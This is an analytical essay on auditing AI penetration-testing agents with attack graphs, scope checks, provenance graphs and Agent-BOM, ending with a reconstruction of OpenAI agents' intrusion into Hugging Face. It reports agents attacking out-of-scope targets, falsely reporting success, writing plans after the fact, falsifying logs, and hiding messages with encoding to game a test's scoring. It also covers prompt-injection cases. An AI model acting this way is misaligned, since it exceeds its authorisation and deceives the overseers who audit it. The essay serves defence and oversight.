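An error of 0.1 in the estimate for e2 changes the result by 0.056, more than the same error in any other estimate, so the owner should spend the most effort on measuring e2. Blocking e2 helps least, however, because the benefit of blocking an exploit is its sensitivity multiplied by its current probability, and e2 seldom works. In this example it would therefore be a mistake to use sensitivity to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, although Matthews and colleagues suggest doing so.

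Even the choice of whether to block e2 or e4 depends on uncertain probabilities. Blocking e4 is better only if e2 is less likely to work than e3 followed by e4, which has a probability of 0.3. Twenty runs are too few to establish this, because the interval for e2 reaches 0.42. Blocking both reduces the chance of a successful attack to zero whatever the probabilities are, provided the graph contains every path.

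### Attack–defence trees

The calculations so far treat a blocked exploit as blocked for good. Barbara Kordy, Sjouke Mauw and colleagues introduced attack–defence trees in 2010 to include the defender's moves and the attacker's answers to them. Each attack node can have a defence beneath it, and each defence can have a counter-attack. For D, the tree could look like this:

- Control D (OR)
  - Go straight from W: e1 and e2
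    - Defence: block e2
  - Go through F: e1, e3 and e4
    - Defence: close the connection from F to D, which blocks e4
      - Counter-attack: reopen the connection with a stolen administrator account

If the attacker has a 10% chance of reopening the connection, closing it leaves a 0.179 chance of losing D instead of 0.16.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) describes each outcome with two lists of ones and zeros, one for the defences in use and one for the attack steps. If the defences are listed in the order above, 01 means that the owner closes the connection but leaves e2 alone. Against this defence, an attack of 1100, which uses e1 and e2, succeeds, while 1011 fails unless the attacker reopens the connection. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the tree is in effect a game. A 2010 technical report proves that attack–defence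 trees are equivalent to a class of two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss.

### Choosing defences under a budget

Suppose blocking e2 costs 2 units and closing the connection from F to D costs 3. The table leaves out the counter-attack and uses the hours of effort from the earlier attack tree.

| Defence | Cost | Attacker's least effort | Chance of reaching D |
|---|---|---|---|
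| None | 0 | 9 hours | 0.352 |
| Block e2 | 2 | 9 hours | 0.24 |
| Close F to D | 3 | 14 hours | 0.16 |
| Both | 5 | No known path | 0 |

An option belongs to the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. All four options belong to it when judged by cost and probability, but blocking e2 alone doesn't when judged by cost and effort, because it costs 2 units and leaves the easiest path open. An auditor judging whether the owner spent money sensibly therefore needs to know which measure the owner used.

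With a budget of 4 units, the owner should close the connection. A budget of 5 covers both defences, which together reduce the chance by 0.352, more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.304. Ranking defences individually can miss such combinations. Checking every combination is easy here, but 20 defences would have over a million combinations.

Poolsappasit and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random plans, repeatedly combines and alters the better ones, and keeps those that balance cost against the damage an attacker could still do. It searches quickly but may not find the best plan. Its results also depend on the cost that someone in the organisation assigns to each kind of damage, so an auditor should ask for those figures along with the plan.

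### The Meta Attack Language

Building a graph with defences by hand for every network would take too long. Pontus Johnson, Robert Lagerström and Mathias Ekstedt published the Meta Attack Language in 2018 so that experts could describe a type of system once and reuse the description. A simplified description of a machine could be:

```
asset Machine {
  | connect     -> takeControl
  # patched     -> takeControl
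  & takeControl -> neighbours.connect
}
```

The symbol `|` marks a step that any one of its preceding steps enables, `&` marks a step that needs all of them, and `#` marks a defence. Here an attacker who connects to an unpatched machine takes control of it and can then connect to its neighbours. An analyst only has to list W, F and D, their connections and which of them are patched, and software generates the graph. An auditor can review these few lines of rules separately from the facts about a particular network.

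The language also lets experts give each step a distribution of times instead of a single probability, which helps answer questions about timing that MulVAL's facts don't cover. If e4's duration is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten hours, an attacker who controls F has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, of finishing it within one hour. An auditor could use this figure to judge whether a one-hour wait for human approval was acceptable.

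### How the public catalogues fit together

Suppose e4 works because the database on D doesn't properly check who is connecting. If one team describes e4 in its graph as a database flaw and another describes it in its log as lateral movement, an auditor may not realise that they mean the same step. Public catalogues provide shared names.

| Catalogue | What an entry identifies | Label for e4 |
|---|---|---|
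| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One vulnerability in a particular product | The vulnerability's own number, in the form CVE-year-number |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | The type of weakness behind it | CWE-287, Improper Authentication |
| CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) | A general way of attacking such a weakness | CAPEC-115, Authentication Bypass |
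| ATT&CK | A technique that intruders use, grouped by purpose | T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services, under lateral movement |
| D3FEND | A countermeasure | D3-NTF, Network Traffic Filtering |

A CVE record usually names a CWE type, and CWE and CAPEC entries refer to each other. D3FEND connects countermeasures to ATT&CK techniques through the things both affect, such as network traffic. If a log shows T1210 used against D, an auditor can look up which countermeasures apply and check whether the owner had any in place.

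The labels differ in how much detail they keep. A CVE number is precise enough to check whether an update fixes e4, but T1210 could apply equally to e2, e3 and e4, so an auditor who has only ATT&CK labels can't tell which route the agent took into D. CERT/CC points out that misconfigurations never receive a CVE number, and neither does a stolen password. If the attacker had entered D with a stolen password, ATT&CK would have a label for the step (T1078, Valid Accounts), but EPSS would have no score for it because EPSS scores only CVEs. None of the five catalogues records whether the owner had authorised the step.

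### Judging a defensive agent's choice

Suppose a defensive agent isolates F after an alert from F that later proves false. Whether the agent acted reasonably depends on the information it had when it acted.

Suppose the detector on F raises an alert 90% of the time when an intruder controls F and 5% of the time otherwise. Losing D would cause 100 units of harm. Isolating F causes 10, and isolating D causes 30 because the website on W needs the database. The attacker has not yet tried to enter D. The table gives the expected harm from each action after the alert, including the remaining risk to D. The middle column is for a network that is certainly under attack, and the last column is for one where the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 before the alert.

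| Action | Attack certain | Attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 63.8 | 0.5 |
| Isolate F | 29.5 | 10.2 |
| Isolate D | 30.0 | 30.0 |

If an attack is certain, the alert makes it 92% likely that the intruder controls F, and isolating F is reasonable. Isolating D would have been almost as good, so an auditor shouldn't criticise an agent for choosing either. If attacks are rare, the same alert makes it only 0.7% likely that an intruder controls F, and the agent should have looked for more evidence first.

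Muñoz-González and colleagues recommend setting the attacker's starting probability to 1. With a lower value, evidence on one path also raises the probabilities on unrelated paths, which they consider misleading. But if nobody knew whether there was an attacker, evidence of one should raise every probability. Their choice suits an investigation after staff have confirmed an intrusion, and their model assumes that someone has already discarded the false alarms. A defensive agent usually has to act before anyone has done either.

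The auditor may not need an exact starting probability, because with these costs isolating F is better than doing nothing whenever the probability of an attack, as estimated before the alert, was above about 3.6%. If staff had confirmed a break-in on W that morning, the probability was clearly above that threshold, and on an ordinary day it was probably below it. The organisation should set the costs and detector error rates before an incident, because someone defending the agent afterwards could choose figures that justify almost any action. The agent's record also needs to include the version of the graph it used and the alerts it had received when it acted. Some defensive agents learn their policies by trial and error and never calculate such figures, but an auditor can still use the organisation's figures to check whether the action was reasonable.

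## Agents that plan on an attack graph

An agent can also use an attack graph to plan its own steps, which lets a reviewer check the plan before any command runs. Reviewing the commands is much slower. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which an agent issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

A plan for the example network could have three lines: use e1 to take W, use e3 to take F, and write the report. Each attack step would state its preconditions. For e3, these include control of W and a connection from W to F, both of which a reviewer can check against the latest evidence. A plan records only what the agent intends to do, so an auditor still has to compare it with the action log afterwards.

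### Task trees and task graphs

Developers originally gave agents explicit plans to keep them from losing track of their work. *PentestGPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, with people carrying out the models' instructions. The models failed most often because they lost earlier results. They also tended to pursue the latest lead and neglect the others.

The remedy was a task tree, a numbered outline in which each task has a status such as "to-do" or "completed". The model builds the tree from the tester's goal and updates it from summaries of tool output. After each update, the system checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, and sends the tree back to the model if anything else has changed. The model then recommends one open task, a separate session turns it into commands, and a person runs them.

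This check protects the structure of the tree but doesn't verify that its entries are true. If the model mistakes a failed login for a successful one, it can mark the task as completed without changing anything else. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025), a later study of the same approach, also has the model recommend whether to update a task's status. A reviewer should therefore treat "completed" as the model's assessment and look at the tool output.

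Each task in a tree has only one parent, but an attack step may need several earlier results. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which each task lists the tasks that must come before it. Each task's entry also records its instruction, command and result, and whether it finished and succeeded, so an auditor can see the purpose of a command next to its output. Separate agents handle reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, and each passes a summary to the next.

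After a task runs, VulnBot's planner writes a new task list and a program merges it with the old one. The merge keeps completed tasks but drops unfinished ones that the new list omits. If the agent had planned to use e2 but a later list left it out, the final graph would not show the earlier plan, so an auditor needs every version of the graph.

VulnBot can leave tasks to a person, but only those its planner labels as manual rather than automatic. This is a poor approval gate because the model's own labels determine what the person will see.

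Agents can also share a graph continuously. In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026), a planner, an executor and a memory agent work from one shared state, and the memory agent looks up earlier findings in a knowledge graph for the planner. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) points out that sharing reasoning in this way adds trust boundaries. If one agent wrongly records that it controls F, the others may base their plans on that error, and an auditor will need to know which agent made the entry.

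### Incalmo's high-level steps

In Incalmo, a language model plans attacks using five kinds of step: scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges and copying data out. Ordinary programs turn each step into commands. Incalmo records the machines and services it finds in a database, which it updates as results arrive. A separate component searches the database for possible attack paths. The model can query both the database and this component before choosing the next step.

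A reviewer of an Incalmo plan would read "move from W to F" instead of the commands that carry it out. The program that makes the move looks for known exploits that fit F and runs them, so a reviewer who approves the move approves whichever exploits the program finds, even though that line doesn't specify any.

The planner writes its steps as short Python functions, and one function can attack several machines. On the example network, a function that attacks every machine W can reach would attack both F and D, even though its code might not name D. The reviewer or an automatic check therefore needs the list of machines that the function produces.

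### Graphs built by logic and graphs used as memory

Incalmo uses a simple path search that tries every possibility. In September 2026, Stevanovic and Wachter proposed giving agents graphs from MulVAL instead. People check some of the rules that language models helped write, and no language model helps derive the paths during a test. A reviewer can trace each step back to the scan results behind it.

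The rules have two layers. The upper layer describes general ATT&CK techniques, and the lower layer connects them to what scanners can detect. An organisation can adapt the lower layer to its own systems without rewriting the upper one.

Stevanovic and Wachter suggest that such graphs could serve as guardrails that allow the agent to take only steps on a derived path. They cite EntaiLLM, a system that carries out a path proposed by a language model only if the path follows from a graph of expert knowledge. In their own results, however, nearly half of the graphs lacked a vulnerability that the exercise required, so a strict guardrail would have blocked the intended solution in those cases. Sending steps that aren't in the graph to a person would avoid this, but would require more approvals.

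A month later, dos Santos (2026) described in *Thinking in Graphs* how a general coding agent could use a graph database as its memory. The database holds findings, attack steps, passwords, machines and the links between them, such as "this finding enables that step". When a tool runs, the harness saves the output to a file and computes its hash. The agent adds a finding to the graph with a reference to that file, and links the finding to the steps it makes possible. The agent then queries the database to see what it can do next and whether a path to the goal exists.

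The system counts only findings marked as confirmed when it calculates how serious a path is. In the test case, it raised three findings from medium to critical because they lay on paths to full control of the network. A query for one path returned about 2% as much text as the stored record of the whole test. However, dos Santos wrote the graph of 48 nodes and 50 links by hand and ran each measurement once. The results show that the queries work, but not that an agent would fill in the graph correctly.

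The saved evidence also supports only the findings, not the links between them. An agent could have good evidence of a weakness on F and still be wrong that it opens a way into D, so a reviewer who follows a path through the database has to check each link separately.

### Refusing e2 before it runs

Suppose the agent in the example network has used e1 to take W and now proposes e2. A program outside the agent's control checks the proposal against two rules, in the notation used earlier for MulVAL:

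```
possible(X) :- exploit(X, S, T), controls(S), reaches(S, T).
allowed(X)  :- possible(X), exploit(X, S, T), inScope(T).
```

The scope contributes two facts, `inScope(w)` and `inScope(f)`. D is off limits because nobody listed it. The program produces this record:

| Condition | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls W | Yes | Session in W's own log |
| W can reach D | Yes | Firewall rules |
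| e2 works from W against D | Yes | Scanner report |
| D is in scope | No | Scope, version 2 |
| Decision | Refused: target out of scope | Rule version and time of the check |

All the technical preconditions hold, so the attack would probably have worked, but the program blocks it and no attack traffic reaches D. An auditor can see from this record that the agent tried to leave its scope and why the attempt failed. A command log might show only a failed connection to D, which could equally mean that the database was down.

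The agent then proposes e3, which meets every condition, and the program allows it. Once the new session appears in F's own log, the program adds `controls(f)` to the facts. This makes e4 possible, but the program would refuse it for the same reason as e2.

The program should test every condition even after one has failed. If the agent had proposed e4 before it controlled F, and the program had stopped at the missing precondition, the record would show a planning mistake but not the attempt to attack D.

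The agent must not be able to edit the facts that the check depends on, especially the scope. In dos Santos's design, the agent can read the database freely but needs approval for each write. Recording a single finding and its links takes two writes in his example, so a long test would bring back approval fatigue. It would be more practical to let the agent add its own findings freely and keep the scope and the confirmed facts in a separate store that it can only read.

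### Graphs drawn by models and by experts

An agent that builds its own graph may get it wrong. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this by giving logs of five real security exercises to five language models: GPT-4o, o3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and alias0, a model from the researchers' own company. They compared the 25 resulting graphs with ones drawn by outside professionals, looking at the number of nodes, the number marked as vulnerable, whether the model had identified the vulnerability, and how well the graph represented the exercise.

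The models found 70% to 90% of the experts' key nodes. They took less than a minute per graph, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The nodes the models missed were often early reconnaissance or the final report. The researchers judged that the model identified the vulnerability in 24 of the 25 graphs. Their standard was lenient, because in two exercises the expert marked two vulnerable nodes and every model marked only one.

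The 70% to 90% figure also doesn't count nodes that models wrongly added or links they misplaced, and both kinds of error occurred. In the longest exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the expert had marked two, and some of the extra nodes were parts of the exercise's report. In another, o3 left an intermediate step out of the attack path. For an audit, a missing step can be worse than a missing node elsewhere, because the reviewer may conclude that the agent went straight from one machine to another.

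The researchers' software then alters each graph so it can calculate the best strategies for an attacker and a defender. It removes dead ends that contain no vulnerability, adds artificial links to join separate parts of the graph, and limits the graph to 25 nodes, however long the log is. These changes are reasonable for planning, but they could remove a failed attempt to attack D or add a connection that never existed, so an auditor should work from the unaltered graph.

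### Evidence about success and evidence about audits

Most of these researchers measured whether agents reached their goals.

| Design | Model | Targets | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | GPT-4 | 11 easy and medium machines | 5 solved | 8 solved |
| VulnBot | Llama 3.1 405B | 33 exercises | 3 solved | 10 solved |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines | 3 successes | 37 successes |
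| Summary of an attack graph, written by a model | alias1 | One exercise, run repeatedly | 2 of 15 runs | 6 of 14 runs |

VulnBot's exercises come from *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), which combines 22 basic exercises with 11 based on published vulnerabilities. Success for Incalmo meant reaching at least one important machine or data set in any of five attempts. It reached all such targets in only nine of the 40 networks, and no defender tried to stop it.

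The improvements are large, but planning was not the only change in either design. PentestGPT also split its work between separate sessions, and VulnBot added specialised agents. Removing individual parts gives a better idea of what helped. Without the module that maintains the task tree, PentestGPT completed 53.6% as many subtasks as the full system and did worse than GPT-4 alone.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo with parts removed on ten networks, using ten models. Without the five high-level steps, it never succeeded. When they kept those steps but stopped the planner from querying the database and the attack graph, it succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The high-level steps therefore mattered more than the database and graph combined. The effect of the graph alone is unknown because the researchers removed access to both together.

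In the last row of the table, the agent received a new model-written summary of its graph about every 80 tool calls. The abstract reports that this summary raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9% (6 of 14 runs). But the agents that succeeded in 20.0% of runs (3 of 15) also had a summary, which a program wrote from a template. Agents with no summary succeeded in 13.3% of runs (2 of 15). If the model-written summary made no difference compared with no summary, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 11% of the time. Agents with the template summary succeeded only once more than agents with no summary, which is a hint that any benefit came more from the model's advice than from the graph.

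Newer models may need less help. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents with short prompts, and the coding agents scored higher than most of the specialised systems. Kong and colleagues found that even an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, gained nothing from PentestGPT once they had automated the human operator's part. The model solved three of the 33 exercises with PentestGPT and three without it. If explicit plans stop improving results, developers will have little reason to keep them except to make audits easier.

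There is much less evidence that these graphs do make audits easier. None of these experiments compared how well people find mistakes with and without a graph. Stevanovic and Wachter tested how their graphs were built, and dos Santos tested database queries. Gioacchini and colleagues found that human assistance raised their agent's success rate from 21% to 64%, but they didn't measure how well people caught the agent's errors. Peng and colleagues had more than 15 researchers review over 1,500 logs, which took four months. This shows that reviewers badly need a shorter record, but the study didn't test whether a graph would be an adequate one.

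A suitable experiment would give one group of reviewers the plans from a set of runs and another group the full command logs. Some runs would contain a step outside the scope, and others would contain a command that wasn't in the plan. Reviewers with only the plan could not find the extra commands, so a third group should receive both. If the third group missed more of the extra commands than the group with only the logs, it would suggest that having a plan discourages people from reading the log.

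### Ways a plan can mislead a reviewer

Agents' plans sometimes include things that don't exist. In the exercises that Peng and colleagues used, an agent proves its success by finding hidden text called a flag. Eight of the 13 systems reported a false flag at least once, for example by mistaking an encoded string for the real flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 didn't eliminate the problem. In a task graph, an error like this would appear as a completed goal, and the agent might stop there.

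Facts that the agent recorded correctly can become outdated. If F restarts after the agent has taken it, the agent's session ends. Unless something removes `controls(f)` from the graph, the check will keep approving steps from F that can no longer work. It would be more serious if the owner removed F from the scope on Wednesday and the check still used Tuesday's version. In dos Santos's system, some calculations run on a snapshot of the database, and the agent must make a new snapshot after each change or it will reason from the old one. The summaries that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested could be up to 80 tool calls out of date. Immediately before each step runs, the check on that step should look up the current scope and retest the facts it needs.

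An agent may also have a good graph and not use it. Singer and colleagues often saw Incalmo's planner stop after reaching one target when a query would have revealed more paths. In one run, the planner spent an extra 35 minutes taking over 15 web servers that it already controlled. For an audit, the wasted effort matters less than the risk that the agent will act without checking the graph. Refusing e2 in the plan therefore doesn't stop the agent from reaching D unless the owner has closed every other route there.

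The hardest plan to detect is one that an agent writes to justify a choice it has already made. The agent might settle on e2 because it has seen similar attacks before, then list the preconditions that support it and leave out e3. If the harness logs each plan before it releases the command, an auditor can at least rule out a plan written after the action, but the log can't show whether the agent had already settled on e2 when it began writing. If the graph service, not the agent, also records every step available when the plan was written, a reviewer can check whether e3 was available and in scope and, if so, ask why the agent proposed e2.

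## Rebuilding an attack path from logs

Auditors sometimes have to start from damage instead of a plan. Suppose the owner of the example network finds after the test that a customer record on D has changed. The auditor has logs from three machines and must work out how it happened, which they can do by combining the logs into a provenance graph. A provenance graph contains only recorded events, unlike an attack graph, which contains every route an attacker could take.

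### From events to a graph

The software that builds the graph turns each log entry into two nodes, such as a process (a running program) and a file, joined by an edge. The edge points in the direction of influence, so it runs from a program to a file it writes, and from a file to a program that reads it. Each edge stores the log entry's time and a reference to the entry.

The table shows ten edges from the test. P and Q are processes that the agent started on W and F.

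| Event | Time | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Agent's machine | Web server program on W |
| 2 | 10:03 | Web server program | P |
| 3 | 10:06 | P | File service on F |
| 4 | 10:07 | File service | Q |
| 5 | 10:11 | Q | Notes file on F |
| 6 | 10:15 | Web server program | Database program on D |
| 7 | 10:18 | Q | Database program |
| 8 | 10:19 | Database program | Customer record |
| 9 | 10:25 | Web server program | Database program |
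| 10 | 10:31 | Customer record | Weekly sales report |

Events 6 and 9 are routine, because the website needs the database to build pages for visitors. The table leaves out replies, which carry information the other way and would add more edges.

To trace backward, the auditor starts at the changed record and follows the edges in reverse. A cause can't come after its effect, so the times along a path from cause to effect must never decrease:

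t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₖ

Only event 6, from the web server, and event 7, from Q, had reached the database program by 10:19. Event 9 came too late. From Q, the trace goes back through events 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the agent's machine. In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen built a tool that traces intrusions this way.

A forward trace from Q shows what else the agent may have affected. It reaches the notes file, the database, the customer record and finally the sales report, which someone now has to check.

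The auditor then prunes the graph. The backward trace has already dropped events 5, 9 and 10. In a real log, software would also merge repeated events between the same two nodes and drop temporary files that only one process used. The software should prune a copy of the graph, because an event that is irrelevant to one question may matter for another. For example, whoever cleans up F needs to know about the notes file, even though it seems unrelated to the change on D.

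### Dependency explosion

The backward trace gives two routes to the customer record. One goes through F. The other goes straight from the web server to the database and looks like e2, which the agent never used. This false route appears because the same web server program handled the agent's connection at 10:02 and a visitor's page at 10:15. The log doesn't record which input led to which output, so the graph must include every earlier input as a possible cause of every later output.

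This is dependency explosion, and it gets worse the longer a program runs. If the database program had been running for 90 days with 2,000 connections a day, the changed record would have about 180,000 possible causes. Most would lead back to the web server and from there to every visitor the website had during that time.

One remedy is to split a long-lived program into smaller units. Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu proposed this in 2013, after observing that such programs mostly repeat a loop that handles one request at a time. If each request gets its own node, the agent's connection belongs to the unit that started P and the visitor's page belongs to a different one, so event 6 drops out of the trace. The remaining six events form the path e1, e3, e4, with two events for each exploit. However, requests can affect each other through shared memory. If the agent's request had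 altered a stored page that the visitor's request then used, a split that ignored shared memory would have removed a real cause.

Software can instead follow the data, by marking everything that came from the agent and recording where the marks spread. This is more precise but usually slows programs down considerably. Faster methods only reduce what the auditor has to read. The auditor can look at the hour before the change, but would miss any preparation the agent did a week earlier. Software can also rank events by how unusual they are and follow the rarest first. This works badly when the agent has a valid password and uses the operating system's own tools, because all its events may be common.

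The same problem is harder to fix in agents built on language models. Each reply from the model can depend on everything in its context, the text it receives before replying. If an agent takes 100 actions and keeps every result in its context, any of the 99 earlier actions could have helped cause the last one, and the whole run has 4,950 possible links between actions. Splitting the run at each turn of the agent's loop doesn't help, because the text carries over from one turn to the next. A system log contains none of these links, since they lie inside the harness and the model.

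### Agent-BOM

In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed Agent-BOM to record the part of a path that runs through the agent. The name stands for Agent Bill of Materials, after the lists of components that software makers provide with their products. They define the graph as:

B = (A, V, E, α)

A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the edges, and α a function that attaches security information to them. This information can include where a text came from, whether anyone authenticated it, and whether a user confirmed an action.

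The nodes form two layers. The static layer holds what an agent can draw on, such as its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds the outside input, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observed results of a run. Some edges connect the layers, for instance when a decision selects a tool or an action writes to memory. Others connect agents that exchange messages, share memory or delegate tasks.

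Suppose a document on F falsely stated that D was in scope, and the agent copied this into its notes at 10:11. The system-level trace dropped the notes file because no process read it afterwards. The document would have influenced the attack on D through the model's context, which the system logs don't cover. In Agent-BOM, the document would be a node connected by edges to the agent's context, and through it to the agent's reasoning and decision.

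An audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts. The table applies the researchers' rule for tool misuse to this case.

| Part | What the auditor looks for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A node or edge where something looks wrong | The tool used against D |
| Backward trace | Where it came from | The decision, the context and the document on F |
| Forward trace | What it led to | The tool's result and the changed customer record |
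| Conditions for judgment | Facts that must all hold | The command was dangerous, an untrusted source influenced it, and its effect went beyond the task |

If the owner had mistyped the scope document, the backward trace would end at the owner's instructions. The second condition would then fail, so the rule would not report tool misuse.

The rule would also fail to flag an agent that had the correct scope, read nothing hostile and attacked D anyway. Li and colleagues wrote ten rules, one for each risk on a list by the security organisation OWASP, and none clearly covers this case. Most check for an untrusted source, a tampered message or a malicious component. The format allows a simpler rule that flags every action against a target outside the scope, whatever led to it, and the owner should add one for a penetration test.

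To evaluate the method, Li and colleagues built a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent framework with memory, email and other tools, and used GPT-5 as the model. The plugin builds the static layer from code and configuration files and the runtime layer from logs. It also records how OpenClaw assembles the text it sends to the model, which ordinary logs often omit. The researchers then staged four attacks:

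- A deletion command stored in memory during one session destroyed the agent's workspace in a later one.
- An add-on for weather reports read private files and sent them to an outside address.
- A forged message changed one agent's goal, and the error spread to another agent.
- A malicious agent got another agent to send an email without the user's confirmation.

In all four attacks, the graph connected the source to the damage. The first result is the most useful for auditors because the cause and effect were in different sessions, and a log of either one alone would not have shown the connection. But the researchers chose the attacks and wrote the rules. They report no error rates and no harmless runs to test for false alarms, and they did not test whether auditors work better with the graph than with ordinary logs.

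Agent-BOM also depends on honest and complete recording. The researchers assume that nobody can tamper with evidence collection, but Dai and colleagues' falsified harness logs show that this assumption can fail. The graph also doesn't identify which text in a long context influenced a decision. If the agent had read 30 documents, a backward trace could reach all 30. A reasoning node contains only what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that long-term memory and groups of agents are among the hardest cases, and that pruning paths between agents needs more work.

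### The Hugging Face reconstruction

After the July 2026 intrusion, investigators at Hugging Face had to rebuild the attack path without knowing whose agents had attacked them or why. In the company's technical timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), they write that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Agents also increase the number of routes an attacker can try.

The most useful evidence came from a computer hosted by another firm, which the agents had used as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's account of the analysis. Investigators matched the log entries to commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test they were taking. They then compared these actions with Hugging Face's own logs, including those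 of the machines that process datasets. The comparison helped to show which of the agents' attempts had taken effect.

Hugging Face's interactive replay arranges the 17,613 recovered actions and their clusters in nine phases and two stages, before and after the agents entered the company's systems. A reader can start with the phases and go down to individual actions. Some such structure was necessary because thousands of failed attempts hid the path that succeeded, as dyb's *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit* reports, citing the company's summary.

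Hugging Face says a system that uses language models to sort security alerts first detected the intrusion. Analysis agents then went through the whole action log to rebuild the timeline, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it had no manual reconstruction to compare with, so there is little evidence of how many mistakes the agents made.

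The models also helped to decode the attacking agents' messages, which, according to noze, carried checksums (short values computed from the contents) and sequence numbers. An ordinary program can use the checksums to confirm that a message was decoded correctly, and the sequence numbers to look for gaps. No such test exists for the judgment that an action was a decoy, so an auditor reviewing the reconstruction should spend more time on those judgments, starting with actions the models labelled harmless.

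The investigators first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but these refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, argues in an article for the training company SANS that organisations should test such a model before they need one. An auditor should also record which model and version did the analysis, so that others can repeat it.

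The forward trace let investigators rule out some damage. The agents had gained permission to change the company's source code, so investigators reviewed the code and compared published packages with their expected hashes. According to noze, they found no unauthorised changes and used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database. However, OpenAI reports that its agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change, and that the proposal was later closed and its branch deleted. Both accounts can be right if investigators reviewed only the code that remained, because an auditor who inspects only the final state can miss an action that was later reversed.

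Hugging Face had only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most, but not all, of their encoded programs. In its first disclosure, it described tens of thousands of automated actions but a log of just over 17,000 events, so the log may cover only part of what happened.

It was also hard to tell which evidence was real. The agents had left long commentary in the records, along with code from the security test that looked like tools for hiding in a system. According to SANS, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't distinguish this code from real hiding tools. Rebuilding is sensible for a company that needs to be safe quickly, but it can destroy evidence unless somebody copies the old machines first.

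Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its logs either, and on 16 July it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. Four days later, OpenAI made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the files were stored. Tracing an attack back from one organisation to another depends on shared identifiers like these.

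Hugging Face's timeline describes a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which had access to transcripts inside OpenAI, later concluded that roughly 700 agents were involved and that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what happened on its machines but weak evidence of the number of agents and their goals.

More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers decoded over 80,000 pieces of agent-written code from links that had stayed public for more than two months. Some could be decrypted only with keys stored in others. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and said it duplicated code the company already had, but it had not known about this collection of links. The 80,000 pieces can't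 be compared directly with the 17,613 actions because an agent could store the same code many times. If all the pieces are duplicates, they mainly corroborate the company's reconstruction.

### Comparing the log with the plan

Hugging Face had no plan to compare the agents' actions with, but the owner of a penetration test usually has one. Conformance checking, a technique from process mining, compares a log with a model of how the work should have gone. Process mining uses event logs to study how organisations carry out tasks such as handling an insurance claim.

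Suppose the agent's plan for the example network has five steps: scan W, use e1, use e3, delete the test account that e3 leaves on F, and write the report. The auditor first translates the raw log into steps of the same kind. The exploits and the notes file come from the provenance graph, and the scan and the report come from the harness's log. Software then aligns the plan with the logged steps, leaving as few steps as possible unmatched.

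| Plan | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan W | 09:58, scan of W | Match |
| Use e1 | 10:02, e1 against W | Match |
| Use e3 | 10:06, e3 against F | Match |
| None | 10:11, notes file saved on F | Done but not planned, in scope |
| None | 10:18, e4 against D | Done but not planned, out of scope |
| Delete the test account on F | None | Planned but not done |
| Write the report | 10:40, report written | Match |

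The owner has to delete the account on F, because an intruder could use it. The notes file is probably harmless, but the auditor should read it, since it may explain the next step. The attack on D breached the scope. The auditor would have found it even if the plan had included it, because the last check compares each action with the scope, not the plan.

A common way to summarise the comparison is a fitness score, which is 1 if everything matches and 0 if nothing does:

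fitness = 1 − (unmatched steps ÷ all steps in the plan and the log)

Here the score is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73. A run that saved a second notes file instead of attacking D would get the same score. An auditor can give out-of-scope actions more weight, but reporting them separately is simpler, because a high score shouldn't make up for a breach.

It is also better for the plan to specify only the order that matters, such as e1 before e3 and any approval before the action it permits. If several sub-agents work at once, as in ARTEMIS, a plan written as a strict sequence will produce many differences that don't matter. Agents also change their plans for good reasons, so the auditor should compare each action with the version of the plan in force at the time. Otherwise an agent could attack D, add e4 to its plan afterwards and get a perfect match.

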